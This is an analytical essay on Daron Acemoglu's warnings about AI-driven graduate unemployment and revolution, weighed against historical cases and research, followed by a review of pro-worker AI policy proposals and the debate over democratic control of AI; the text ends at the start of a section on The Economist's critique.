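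Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 11% in three and a half years, while employment in other occupations has grown. Graduates are more likely than other young people to work in exposed jobs, so the fall needed to reach Acemoglu's threshold could be smaller for them, but it would be at least 26% even if all their jobs were exposed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. If that happened quickly and nothing replaced those jobs, the loss would be roughly enough to reach the threshold.

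A hiring freeze could get the newest graduates there much sooner, and the usual statistics would partly hide it. The New York Fed's unemployment rate covers graduates across six years of age. If one class in six had 30% unemployment and the other five stayed at 5%, the published rate would be only about 9%. The rate is now 5.2%, so unemployment in the newest class can't be near 30% unless almost all the older graduates have work. If the five older classes were at the 2019 rate of 3.6%, the newest would be at about 13%.

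The most useful number would be each class's unemployment rate in its first year after graduation, compared with earlier classes at the same point. It should include people who have stopped searching and, ideally, those who return to university because they can't find work, whom Fairlie and Wu's measure leaves out. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures exposure to AI by college major, which would help show whether graduates in exposed subjects are ending up without work or just in different occupations.

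Three other changes would be early warnings. The first is total employment of young workers starting to fall steeply because less exposed occupations have stopped absorbing them. The second is unemployment rising faster among graduates than among young people without degrees, which has not happened so far. The third is an increase in layoffs of young workers in exposed jobs. In the Stanford data, young workers have been leaving or losing those jobs less often than in 2022.

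## Whether graduate joblessness leads to revolution

Acemoglu told Fortune that there had been revolutions "wherever" 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find jobs. He has spent much of his career on a theory of when people revolt, but it gives little support to such a general claim, because in that theory rulers who face a serious threat of revolution can usually find a way to avoid one.

### When a revolution pays

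Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, imagine a country with a small, rich elite that holds power and a much larger group of poorer citizens. If the citizens act together, they can overthrow the elite and share out all of the country's income. But a revolution also destroys part of that income. Let θ be the elite's share of income before the revolution and μ the share that the revolution destroys. The citizens have 1 − θ if they stay at home and 1 − μ if they revolt, so revolution pays when:

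θ > μ

Suppose that 10 rich people and 90 poor people live on a total of $1 million a year, and the rich take 60% of it. The poor share $400,000, or about $4,400 each. A revolution that destroys 45% of the country's income leaves them $550,000, or about $6,100 each, so they gain by revolting. A revolution that destroys 70% leaves them only about $3,300 each, so they are better off accepting the rich people's share.

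The condition makes revolution more likely in unequal countries and less likely where it would do a lot of damage. It leaves out many factors, including unemployment and education. Acemoglu and Robinson write that "our purpose is not to develop a realistic theory of revolutions". They want to understand how the threat of revolution limits what rulers can do.

An elite under threat can send in the army, hand over money or give the citizens the vote. It will prefer force if it would lose little by using force and a lot by allowing democracy. Otherwise it will try money first, because that lets it stay in power.

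### Why citizens may not believe a promise

Offering citizens money often fails to prevent a revolution because they can seldom stay organized for long. A lost war or a bad harvest brings them into the streets, but once they go home, the elite has no reason to keep paying.

In the example, suppose the highest tax the citizens would want raises their income from $400,000 to $600,000 a year. That is more than the $550,000 they would get from a revolution, so they would accept it if they could count on it every year. But if they can threaten the elite only one year in five, they can expect $600,000 in that year and $400,000 in the other four, an average of $440,000, so they do better to revolt while they can. Giving them the vote solves the problem, because they can then set the tax themselves every year.

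The same reasoning leads Acemoglu (2024), in the lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, to the surprising conclusion that citizens are harder to buy off when they can organize less often. If the citizens could organize in four years out of five, they would average $560,000 and leave the elite in place.

The book's historical examples include the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. English peasants marched on London, and the fourteen-year-old Richard II agreed to abolish serfdom and let them rent land at fourpence an acre. After they went home, Richard took back the pardons he had granted, had surviving leaders executed, and claimed that promises made under threat did not count.

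So the theory predicts a revolution only when the citizens are organized, the elite finds repression too costly, its offers are too small or too hard to believe, and it fails to give up power in time. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu made a similar qualification in the interview, describing revolutions as the result of repression, redistribution and the attitudes of a generation. That description summarizes his research much better than the sentence about "wherever".

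### What unemployment changes

Even when a revolution would leave citizens better off as a group, each of them has a reason to stay at home, because everyone benefits if it succeeds, including people who let others face the police. Movements overcome this with ideology or with rewards for those who join. Although the Vietnamese Communists favoured collective farms, they gave land to peasants who cooperated with them.

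Unemployment lowers the cost of joining a protest because that cost includes lost earnings. An engineer with a job who spends a week at protests loses a week's pay and perhaps the job. An unemployed engineer loses very little and can organize a march just as well. Campante and Chor base their explanation of the Arab Spring on this difference in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*. They accept that unemployed graduates are angry, but point out that angry people can also be apathetic.

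AI could make the first condition worse too. If it moves income from workers to the owners of capital, θ goes up. So-so automation, which displaces workers without making the country much richer, would also leave little new income to compensate them.

Eight of the twenty countries where average schooling rose most between 1980 and 2010 belonged to the Arab League, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Job growth in the Arab countries did not keep pace with schooling. Unemployment was high in Tunisia, Egypt and Yemen, which all had major uprisings, and low in Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which had no mass protests.

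Campante and Chor found a similar pattern in surveys from 40 countries. People with at least some secondary education were more willing to demonstrate where schooling had risen a lot, but only if unemployment was also high. Voting, which takes little effort, showed no such clear pattern. In a poll taken after the fall of Hosni Mubarak, 64% of Egyptians who had protested gave low living standards or a lack of jobs as their main reason, while only 19% gave a lack of democracy and political reform.

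They also looked at how often countries changed leaders between 1990 and 2009. A rise of about six percentage points in unemployment went with a 36% higher probability of a change within five years, and the effect was larger where schooling had grown quickly. *'The People Want the Fall of the Regime'*, a companion study, links the same conditions to stronger pressure for democracy, as Acemoglu's theory would predict.

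This is decent evidence that education without opportunity leads to political trouble, but much weaker evidence for Acemoglu's claim. The leader study uses unemployment in the whole workforce, not among graduates, and it counts a prime minister who loses an ordinary election the same as a dictator who flees the country. Campante and Chor decline to claim causation.

They wrote that they "would not be shocked" by some instability in Kazakhstan, and that China could face more of it if it created too few jobs for its graduates. In January 2022 more than 200 people died in unrest in Kazakhstan that began over fuel prices, but the president stayed in office. When official youth unemployment in China passed 21% in June 2023, the government responded by suspending publication of the figure for several months, and no uprising followed.

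### Young populations and surplus graduates

The political scientist Henrik Urdal tested a related idea, that countries with many young people are more violent. His *A Clash of Generations?* (2012) reports that each extra percentage point in the share of adults aged 15 to 24 raises the risk of armed conflict by more than 4%. Where young people make up over 35% of adults, the risk is about 150% higher than in a typical rich country. Young people made up 17% or less of adults in almost every developed country in 2000.

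Urdal's results on education fit poorly with Acemoglu's claim. Countries with many young men had more conflict when few of them had finished secondary school. A study Urdal wrote with Bilal Barakat found no evidence that expanding universities quickly raises the risk of conflict by producing too many graduates. The one exception is in a table of Urdal's earlier results, published by the Wilson Center, which shows a higher risk of terrorism where a large young population coincided with fast growth in higher education. The table shows no such effect for armed conflict or riots.

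These studies don't measure revolution, though. Urdal counts a conflict only if at least 25 people die in battle in a year, so a government that falls to mass demonstrations may not appear in the data. He also measures the growth of higher education rather than whether graduates found work. He still thinks a lack of jobs for them may contribute to instability.

Germany offers a longer test, because it has had too many graduates several times. Titze (1982), in *Enrollment Expansion and Academic Overcrowding in Germany*, identifies four such periods:

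| Period | Who had trouble finding posts | What happened in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to shortly after 1800 | Protestant clergy, lawyers and officials | No revolution, though France had one |
| Mid-1820s to the 1840s | Lawyers at first, Protestant clergy for much longer | Revolutions in 1848 |
| 1880s and 1890s | Almost every academic profession | No revolution |
| 1920s and early 1930s | Tens of thousands of graduates | The Nazis took power in 1933 |

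Only the second period was followed by anything like the revolutions in Acemoglu's theory, and even then the timing fits poorly. The surplus of lawyers had ended by the mid-1830s, more than ten years before the uprisings. Titze does not give unemployment rates, so unemployment may not have reached 30% in any of the four periods.

Titze's figures also show that these gluts tend to end because students notice that a profession is full and choose another. In the late 1870s about a quarter of Prussian school-leavers qualified for university entered the faculty that trained teachers, but ten years later only a tenth did. Many chose medicine or theology instead, and those professions then filled up too. Students today could avoid AI in the same way only if they could tell which professions it won't affect.

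The historian Lenore O'Boyle made the best-known case for a link between graduate joblessness and the revolutions of 1848 in a 1970 article, *The Problem of an Excess of Educated Men in Western Europe, 1800–1850*. France and Germany educated more men than they had suitable positions for, and both had revolutions. Britain, where industry and trade offered more openings, had none. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only three countries, and they differed in other ways. Harvests failed across much of Europe in the mid-1840s, and Britain had already given part of its middle class the vote in 1832, the kind of concession that, in Acemoglu's theory, elites can use to prevent revolution.

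Peter Turchin, who looks for mathematical patterns in history, has turned the idea into a general theory of "elite overproduction". He argues that when a society has many more people who expect powerful positions than positions to give them, some of those who miss out turn against the system and offer to lead other unhappy people. In 2010 he predicted that instability in the United States would peak around 2020. He doesn't think surplus graduates are enough on their own to cause instability, so he also looks for falling living standards among ordinary people and a state that is running out of money.

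A critic in UnHerd objects that such patterns are too easy to find in hindsight, and that voters for the populist right have less education than average. The first objection is serious, since historians can nearly always find some frustrated lawyers before a revolution. The second misses part of the theory, because Turchin expects the surplus elite to lead a revolt, not to make up most of its followers.

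Acemoglu's prediction is an old one. The Spectator (January 1935) warned that hundreds of thousands of educated young men in Europe, Asia and America had no work, and that this was "attended by the greatest dangers". The danger was real in Germany, but Britain and the United States got through the Depression without a revolution, the United States partly by redistributing income through the New Deal.

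### Tunisia, Bangladesh and Nepal

Tunisia is the example that best supports Acemoglu's claim. In December 2010 a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests spread across the country, and within a month President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had fled after 23 years in power. About 23% of Tunisian graduates were unemployed in 2010, compared with 13% of the whole workforce, and the rate was much higher among the youngest graduates.

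Many people believed Bouazizi had a degree. Campante and Chor note that this was untrue, but that the rumour's popularity was a sign of how Tunisian graduates felt. An essay from the Economic Research Forum, a network of Middle Eastern economists, argues that people revolt over the gap between what they expected and what they got, not over hardship itself. If so, graduates who end up in warehouse jobs could be as dangerous to a government as graduates with no job.

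But joblessness was one of several causes of the Tunisian revolution. Tunisians were also angry about police abuse and the wealth of the president's family, trade unions helped organize the protests, and the army would not save Ben Ali. The years after the revolution are even more of a problem for Acemoglu's claim, because graduate unemployment rose to about 30% and stayed around there for years. Tunisians protested and went on strike, but they changed their governments through elections.

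In Bangladesh the connection with graduate jobs was more direct. In June 2024 a court restored a rule that reserved 30% of government posts for descendants of people who fought in the 1971 war of independence. Students wanted those posts badly, because government work is secure and about 12% of people with a university education were unemployed, more than three times the national rate. They demanded an end to the quota.

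On 21 July the Supreme Court cut the quota to 5%, which gave the students most of what they had asked for. But security forces had already killed well over a hundred people, and the protesters now wanted Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina to resign. She fled to India on 5 August. The UN's human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died. These events fit the theory fairly well. The concession came too late, from a state that protesters had no reason to trust, and they could not vote Hasina out because the main opposition had boycotted that year's election as unfair.

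In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, for failing to register with the authorities. Young people were already sharing pictures of politicians' children and their expensive holidays. On 8 September they marched, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day crowds burned the parliament building and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

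Around a fifth of young Nepalis in the labour force had no job, and huge numbers had gone abroad to work. That made the holiday pictures more infuriating. Still, the protesters' main complaint was corruption, and the killings turned a march into an uprising. Nepal also shows the danger of relying too much on elections as a safeguard. It held elections, but the same few ageing party leaders had taken turns as prime minister for years, so voting had changed little.

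### Greece and Spain

If Acemoglu were right that graduate joblessness leads to revolution "wherever" it occurs, Greece should have had one in about 2013, when youth unemployment there reached 58%. In Spain it reached 55% that year. These figures can mislead because they leave out students. Only about one in six Greeks aged 15 to 24 was unemployed, since most of the others were still in education.

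Eurostat's employment rate for recent graduates is a better test. It covers people aged 20 to 34 who finished upper secondary school or university one to three years earlier and are no longer studying. In 2013 only about 40% of them had a job in Greece and about 60% in Spain, compared with three-quarters in the European Union as a whole. Some of the rest were not looking for work, but even if that was true of a third of them, unemployment among recent graduates would have been about 50% in Greece and 31% in Spain. People with degrees did somewhat better than those with only a school certificate, so Spain may have stayed just under Acemoglu's threshold, but Greece was well past it.

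Greece and Spain both had enormous protests, and voters then punished the established parties. In Greece, the socialist party PASOK fell from 44% of the vote in 2009 to under 5% in January 2015, when the radical left party Syriza won. That July, 61% of voters rejected the terms of a new bailout in a referendum. The government accepted a bailout anyway, and lost the 2019 election to the conservatives. In Spain, a new party called Podemos grew out of the protest movement, won about a fifth of the vote in 2015 and joined a coalition government in 2020.

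Someone could call this a political revolution, but then the word would cover any dramatic election. Nobody overthrew the state in either country.

The most likely reason is that Greeks and Spaniards could replace their governments without a revolution. Campante and Chor found a similar pattern when they compared countries that had both high unemployment and large gains in schooling. Between 2005 and 2009, 13 of the 19 such countries outside the Middle East changed their leader at least once, compared with two of the eight in the Middle East, one of which was Iraq after the American invasion. The countries outside the region averaged 8.3 on a ten-point scale of democracy, and those in it averaged 1.1.

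Greece and Spain had other advantages. Parents and grandparents with pensions supported many of the unemployed, and hundreds of thousands of people moved to countries such as Germany. Urdal calls emigration an "escape valve" for countries with many young people. Emigration would not work as well against AI, because it depends on other countries needing workers. A Greek engineer could find a job in Munich in 2013 only because Munich was short of engineers. If AI took over graduate work everywhere, unemployed graduates could not find such jobs abroad.

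The table puts the modern cases side by side. The measures of joblessness differ, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Case | Joblessness | Could voters remove their leaders? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | About 12% of graduates | No, in practice | Prime minister fled |
| Nepal, 2025 | About 20% of young people | Yes, but the same leaders kept returning | Prime minister resigned after riots |
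| Tunisia, 2010 | About 23% of graduates | No | President fled |
| Tunisia, mid-2010s | About 30% of graduates | Yes | Protests, strikes and elections |
| Spain, 2013 | Perhaps 30% of recent school and university graduates | Yes | New parties |
| Greece, 2013 | Perhaps 50% of recent school and university graduates | Yes | Radical party won, then lost, elections |

In this small group of countries, governments fell to uprisings where joblessness was lowest. That is surely partly an accident of which countries are included, and joblessness does not make a government safer. But these cases make it hard to believe that revolution becomes likely once joblessness reaches 30% or 40%. Whether people could remove their rulers peacefully seems to matter much more.

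### Social media

Acemoglu was unsure in June whether social media changes any of this, though he has done some of the research on the question. *The Power of the Street* (2018), which he wrote with Tarek Hassan and Ahmed Tahoun, studied Egypt's protests using the share prices of companies linked to rival political groups. On days when more people gathered in Cairo's Tahrir Square, companies connected to whichever group was in power lost value relative to unconnected companies.

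Twitter activity helped to predict how many people would turn up, but it had no separate effect on share prices, apparently because investors reacted to crowds in the square and not to anger online. The study covers one country with weak institutions, and the link between tweets and crowds may not be causal, since the same events could have produced both.

Stronger evidence comes from Russia. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied how the social network VK affected protests in 2011. VK had spread early in the home towns of people who happened to study alongside its founder, so the researchers could separate its effect from other differences between cities. A 10% increase in VK's reach made a protest 4.6% more likely and raised the number of protesters by 19%. VK seems to have done this by making protests easier to coordinate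 rather than by turning people against the government, which had more support where more people used VK.

So social media probably makes it easier to gather a crowd. Governments have drawn the same conclusion, but blocking access did not keep those of Bangladesh and Nepal in power. Bangladesh shut down the internet for days during the protests, and Hasina fell two weeks later. Nepal's ban brought people out to protest. Afterwards, thousands of young Nepalis used Discord, a chat service built for video gamers, to discuss who should lead an interim government. They favoured the former chief justice Sushila Karki, who got the job.

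It is less clear that social media leads to more revolutions. It could even prevent some, by the logic of Acemoglu's lecture slides. If phones let citizens organize in most years rather than occasionally, rulers have to keep their promises, and people who can count on those promises have less reason to revolt. This works only if citizens can return to the streets whenever they need to, and a government with good surveillance can make that very difficult.

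Acemoglu seems more worried about what social media does to democracies. In August he told Lichtenberg that it creates "a tendency to escalate everything, because that gets attention". Such escalation would make it harder for a country to agree on a response to mass unemployment, such as retraining or a stronger safety net, before people lost patience.

### How much of the claim survives

Acemoglu's claim is wrong as stated, because Greece passed his threshold and had no revolution. Good evidence supports a weaker claim, that educated people with no prospects are more likely to protest, and that their protests can help bring down a government where they have no peaceful way to remove it. None of the research supports 30% or 40% as the threshold for revolution.

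About 5% of young graduates in the United States are unemployed, so even the weaker claim is mostly about the distant future there. If joblessness did rise that far, Greece would be a better guide than Tunisia. The established parties would probably collapse, and new ones would win by promising to tax or restrict AI.

A democracy can also end without a revolution. Many German students supported the Nazis in the early 1930s, and the party came to power through elections and a deal with conservative politicians. In July 2021 Tunisia's elected president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament, and crowds tired of unemployment and political infighting cheered in the streets. Acemoglu's August warning that liberal democracy could not survive mass joblessness fits these cases better than his June warning about revolution.

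Greece stayed peaceful largely because its voters trusted that they could change their government. Acemoglu is not sure that Americans will always be able to change theirs. In August he said he still expected midterm elections in November in which both sides' votes would be counted, but added, "Two years from now, I have no idea."

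## Proposals for redirecting AI and the objections to them

AI that gave graduates more to do would protect against unrest better than any response once they are jobless. Acemoglu complained to Fortune in June that nobody had put forward a reasonable alternative to what the big AI companies offer, but he had helped to write one four months earlier. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) describe the AI they want, explain why companies build too little of it, and list nine policies that might change this.

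### What counts as pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and his co-authors call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. A tool can raise productivity and still fail this test. If an electric cable stripper lets an electrician wire 50% more rooms in a day, but the price of wiring a room then falls by half, the electrician earns 25% less. A robot that lays cable fails more obviously. Ethernet and fibre optics pass, because they gave electricians complicated new systems to plan, install and maintain.

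They also imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States was $79,000 in 2024. The first gives instructions that anyone with a screwdriver can follow, so airlines no longer need to pay for training and experience. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, though it also helps novices compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to repair spacecraft, a field so new that it has few existing workers who could lose out.

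Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has already built an assistant for electricians similar to the second tool. It compares photographs of faulty equipment with past cases that experienced electricians documented, then suggests what to try next. Engineers who use it reportedly finish maintenance reports in half the time, and they can overrule its advice.

An AI tool for teachers could read pupils' answers to short weekly quizzes, identify what each pupil finds difficult, and suggest how to group them for different lessons. Schools might then want more teachers, because small groups need more adults. Nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, could use AI to take on more of the diagnosis and treatment that doctors now do. Acemoglu and his co-authors want looser licensing rules to allow this, a change the American Medical Association has resisted for decades.

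The best evidence that such tools can help comes from a much simpler case. Food couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into a building, and couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews. In 2024 one delivery platform added a chatbot that converts between speech and text. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study that found the gap in reviews closed and the hearing-impaired couriers, who tended to have more experience, then did better than the others.

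### Gans's objections

Gans wrote that the paper "very much annoyed" him. He argues that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability will tend to make that ability cheaper. He compares this with education. People who could read and write did very well when few others could. They lost that advantage once schools taught everybody, but nobody concludes from this that schools are bad for workers.

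Acemoglu and his co-authors recognize this problem. They put tools that let less-trained people do expert work in a separate category, "expertise-leveling", and call the effects ambiguous. But their nurse practitioner example belongs in that category, since the nurse gains and the doctor may lose. They admit that Schneider's tool could also increase competition among electricians, and they have no data on how it affects wages. The only benefit they can quantify is faster reports, and their definition excludes that kind of gain.

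Acemoglu's favourite examples would probably be good for some workers and bad for others. Most people would still want nurses to be able to do more, just as they want schools to teach everyone to read. This suggests that the definition is too strict, not that the tools are a bad idea.

Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which tools will help workers. The teaching assistant might make good teachers more effective, or it might let schools hire people with less training. Acemoglu and his co-authors come close to conceding this when they compare two apps for low-wage workers. One guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results, and the other, Amazon Flex, hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two apps use much the same technology and differ in what the employer wants from it.

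Gans would want to know what the market gets wrong before recommending any policy. Economists could justify action on fossil fuels because nobody was paying for the pollution. He thinks the nine policies are a "laundry list" with no such justification.

This is unfair to at least one argument in the paper. Suppose a worker earns $80,000 a year at a very profitable company but could earn and produce only $60,000 elsewhere. The company gains $10,000 a year by replacing the worker with a machine that costs $70,000 a year. The economy loses $10,000, because it has used $70,000 of machinery to free someone who adds $60,000 elsewhere. This is a market failure in the ordinary sense, and the tax system can create a similar one. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms do aim automation at jobs like this, where pay is higher than workers could get elsewhere.

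### Taxes on workers and machines

Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of between 25.5% and 33.5%. They estimated the rate on equipment and software at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

Machines get the lower rate largely because the law often lets a firm deduct a machine's whole price in the first year, even though the machine may last ten. This postpones a lot of tax. Congress made the immediate deduction permanent for most equipment in 2025.

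To see how the gap could favour automation, suppose a worker would do a job for $74.50 after tax, and a machine's owner would need $90 after tax to have the machine do it.

| Tax rates | Firm's cost with the worker | Firm's cost with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5% on labour, 5% on equipment | $100 | $95 |
| 15% on both | $88 | $106 |
| 18.2% on labour, 26.7% on capital | $91 | $123 |

At the tax rates in the first row, the firm buys the machine and saves $5, but the machine uses $90 of resources to do work that somebody would willingly have done for $74.50. At equal rates, the firm keeps the worker. The gap in the first row is wide enough that the firm would choose a machine even if it cost 27% more than the worker before tax.

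Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo considered the rates in the last row best for the economy. They calculated that adopting them would raise employment by about 4% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. The labour share fell from 58% to 52% between 1981 and 2016, according to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, so the new rates would reverse only about an eighth of the fall.

Equal taxes would mostly prevent so-so automation, where the machine is barely cheaper than the person. They would not save a job that AI can do for a twentieth of the cost, and AI is getting cheaper fast. A firm that rents its AI by subscription can also deduct the fee immediately, as it does wages, so part of the tax advantage goes to the data centre's owner.

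Many economists would object that taxing capital more heavily discourages investment that makes workers more productive. A higher tax on software would also fall on Schneider's assistant as well as on a program that replaces electricians. Still, this proposal has the clearest link to a particular distortion, and it doesn't require officials to judge which software is good for workers.

### Public money, competition and worker voice

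Acemoglu and his co-authors would start with health care and education because the government pays for much of both. Americans spend about 18% of GDP on health care and 6% on education. Public insurance programmes covered $2.1 trillion of health spending in 2023, and public money makes up 92% of school spending. Governments could therefore buy AI that supports nurses and teachers, and insurance programmes could pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with the help of AI.

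They cite a 2009 law as an example of how effective such pressure can be. The law paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalized those that refused, and the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in under a decade. The example also shows that government pressure can spread a technology that many of its users dislike. Many American doctors complain that they have to type into these systems when they should be seeing patients.

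Public research funding is a weaker way to redirect AI because private investment is far larger. Private investors put about $286 billion into American AI in 2025, nearly a hundred times the close to $3 billion a year that the federal government spent on AI research from 2022 to 2024. Acemoglu and his co-authors call the federal spending "surely enough money to move the needle". Public money could still matter in neglected areas, such as how to design AI so that people using it make better decisions, since some combinations of people and AI do worse than either alone. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest competitive prizes. They also note that China lets most of the companies it subsidizes fail, but are unsure that American politicians could tolerate that.

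Acemoglu proposed subsidized demonstration projects in a July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which Huxiu published in Chinese in October. He cited speech recognition as a cautionary example. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got little from the technology for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems. A public project that showed a working product in a school or hospital might have shortened the delay.

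Acemoglu proposes, among other measures, stricter merger review for the largest technology companies and action against predatory pricing by them. Start-ups tend to build what these companies want to buy, so a less concentrated industry might try more kinds of AI. But it might only make automation cheaper. Acemoglu and his co-authors think many employers want AI mainly to cut labour costs, and small developers would have as much reason as large ones to meet that demand.

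The July essay also calls for a tax on digital advertising, which would make holding people's attention less profitable. A company that sells AI by subscription would pay little, so the tax would change social media more than it would change AI at work. NYU Stern says Acemoglu also aims to "discourage manipulative uses of AI", such as chatbots that form addictive relationships with young people.

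He also wants markets in high-quality data, so that experts get paid when developers train models on their work. Acemoglu and his co-authors point out that few employees would choose to train an apprentice meant to replace them, yet some companies record their best workers' performance and use it to build automation. Paying those workers would be fairer, but it would not necessarily save jobs, because a developer could pay a few experts once and still build a system that replaces thousands of others.

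"Worker voice" means giving employees and their unions a say in how employers use AI, including limits on surveillance. Hollywood's screenwriters won such a say by striking in 2023, and their contract stops studios from requiring them to use AI. But few American workers in the private sector belong to a union, and conflict with employers can backfire, since some managers automate partly to weaken a union.

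In his Jacobin review, *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), Gerard Di Trolio writes that Acemoglu's book needs a fuller account of how workers organize. The gap is noticeable because Acemoglu supports unions in general but thinks teachers' unions no longer serve children and so "need to be reconstituted". These unions are among the biggest in the country and represent workers in one of the two sectors where he most wants workers to help develop AI.

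### The safety net

Some people will lose work even if every one of these policies succeeds. Acemoglu and Autor discussed wage insurance in an April interview with the comedian Jon Stewart (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they lose a job and take a lower-paid one, whereas unemployment benefit supports them while they have no job. If someone loses a $60,000 job and finds another at $45,000, a scheme that covered half the gap would pay $7,500 a year for a limited time.

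Wage insurance fits the early evidence on AI quite well, because displaced people seem more likely to end up in a different occupation than without a job. It would not help graduates who have never had a job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

A contributor to Boston Review asked Acemoglu whether the government could just tax the winners and support the losers if AI left 15% or 20% of people without work. Acemoglu says that redirecting AI would be difficult even under the best conditions, so depending on it seems risky.

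Redistribution has a large practical advantage because a government can send people money without predicting what a technology will do. But it cannot provide the "meaningful, dignified lives for workers" that Acemoglu wants, and people who depend on transfers have little power if a later government cuts the payments. In his own theory of revolution, promises of money are hard to believe when the recipients cannot enforce them. Redistribution is compatible with redirecting AI, and strengthening the safety net first would be sensible because it would help even if efforts to redirect AI fail.

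### Who would recognise pro-worker AI?

Cowen raised a practical problem in July. Companies use the same general-purpose models in different ways, so he asked whether a regulator would have to review each company's use and approve it only if it helped workers.

Acemoglu said "absolutely not" on Conversations with Tyler, adding that he had never argued for such a regulator and that nobody today knows enough to be one. He wants instead to encourage pro-worker AI, starting with a change in "the aspirations of tech entrepreneurs and tech companies", and he gives public policy "a supporting role".

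This avoids the worst version of the problem. A regulator who inspected the cleaners' app and Amazon Flex might well find nearly identical software. But officials would still have to make similar judgements on a smaller scale. An official who decides which classroom software deserves a grant has to guess whether it will help teachers or replace them, though a bad guess wastes some money and doesn't ban anything.

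Acemoglu's answer also makes his programme depend on its least developed part. In February he and his co-authors blamed an ideology that treats AGI as the highest goal of computer science, but wrote that, as economists, they had little to say about how to change it. Five months later he told Cowen that changing those aspirations has to come first. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake in their current plans, and it is hard to see why an economist's description of a better plan would lead them to change course.

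Noah Smith worries about vagueness for a different reason. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, he explains that he didn't endorse an open statement calling for steering AI "in a direction that complements humans" because he feared that specific policies would follow later and people would assume he supported them. He traces the idea of steering AI this way to Acemoglu and Johnson's 2023 book *Power and Progress*. His worry is reasonable for the statement but less so for the February paper, which names its policies, though several need much more detail.

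### Democratic control over AI

In October Acemoglu asked on Twitter who should decide how AI develops. He wrote that people in the industry say both that AI will transform every part of life and that experts should be in charge of it. He finds these claims hard to reconcile in a democracy. If AI is even half as important as they say, he wrote, "its direction is for democratic institutions to decide".

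In the exchange that Gans collected, Acemoglu summarizes the case against him in four claims. The first two are that polarization has damaged democratic decision-making and that most citizens don't understand AI well enough to contribute. The other two are that competition between laboratories, or between the United States and China, will restrain developers, and that the leaders of today's AI companies are ethical enough for the public to trust them within those limits.

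Acemoglu finds much of this unconvincing. On polarization, he answers that big decisions sometimes bring a society together. He was similarly hopeful in a Bloomberg interview, saying that people on both sides of politics share "a deep sense of fairness" that bad leadership and social media have obscured (summarized in MIT News' *A Nobel-Winning Economist Has a Warning for Democrats*).

Cowen, who defends something close to the technocratic view, told Acemoglu that an educated elite mostly knows best and should make as many decisions as possible, while everyone else needs to feel included enough not to bring the system down. Acemoglu replied that this attitude caused liberalism's crisis. He values expertise, but he thinks the United States and Europe have created a technocracy that is "insular and too self-confident" and looks down on everyone else.

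The choice is less stark than either of them suggests. Voters don't set interest rates or approve medicines, but elected legislatures give central banks and drug regulators their goals and can change them. A legislature could also set goals for AI without understanding how to train a model. For example, it could decide that public hospitals should use AI to give doctors more time with each patient, and leave experts to choose the software.

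Kasy (2022), in *Democratic control of the means of prediction*, a response to an earlier version of Acemoglu's argument, clarifies what there is to control. An AI system uses data to optimize a reward, so Kasy argues that the public should have a say over who chooses the reward, owns the data and runs the optimization. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the laboratories and national governments. Such an assembly might be less polarized than a parliament, but without a government's backing it would have no obvious way to make companies comply.

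Gans accepts part of Acemoglu's premise and mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its AI without anything like a public convention. But he would still rather deal with harms as they appear than confine AI to safe uses, which he says would stifle experiments and resemble the top-down engineering that Acemoglu criticizes in his own book. Gans admits a personal stake, because he expects that very cautious rules would have banned his start-up, All Day TA.

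*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's introduction to a study by Gans, explains that some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess until people use AI in real markets. Releasing AI to learn about such harms makes sense if a company or government can later withdraw or fix it. If the harm is irreversible, learning about it afterwards is much less useful.

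Reversibility is a better test for uses of AI than "safe" or "unsafe", and it supports Acemoglu's case more than Gans may intend. A school can stop using a bad AI teaching assistant at the end of term. It is much harder to recreate an occupation after employers have stopped training people for it, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A democratic government could leave easily reversed uses alone and demand more evidence before allowing those that are hard or impossible to reverse.

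NYU Stern reports that Acemoglu considers the Democrats the "natural vehicle" for his agenda, especially now that Donald Trump has become close to the technology industry's richest men. If the party adopted it, the direction of AI would become one more issue that divides Democrats and Republicans, and the polarization he hopes to overcome would become a bigger obstacle.

### The Economist's attack

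In August 2026 The Economist published an article about Acemoglu headlined "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". The blog post *I can't help it, the road just rolls out behind me* divides the attack into one part on his research into institutions and another on his work on AI. The magazine argued that his research into institutions rests on poor evidence and an imprecise theory.

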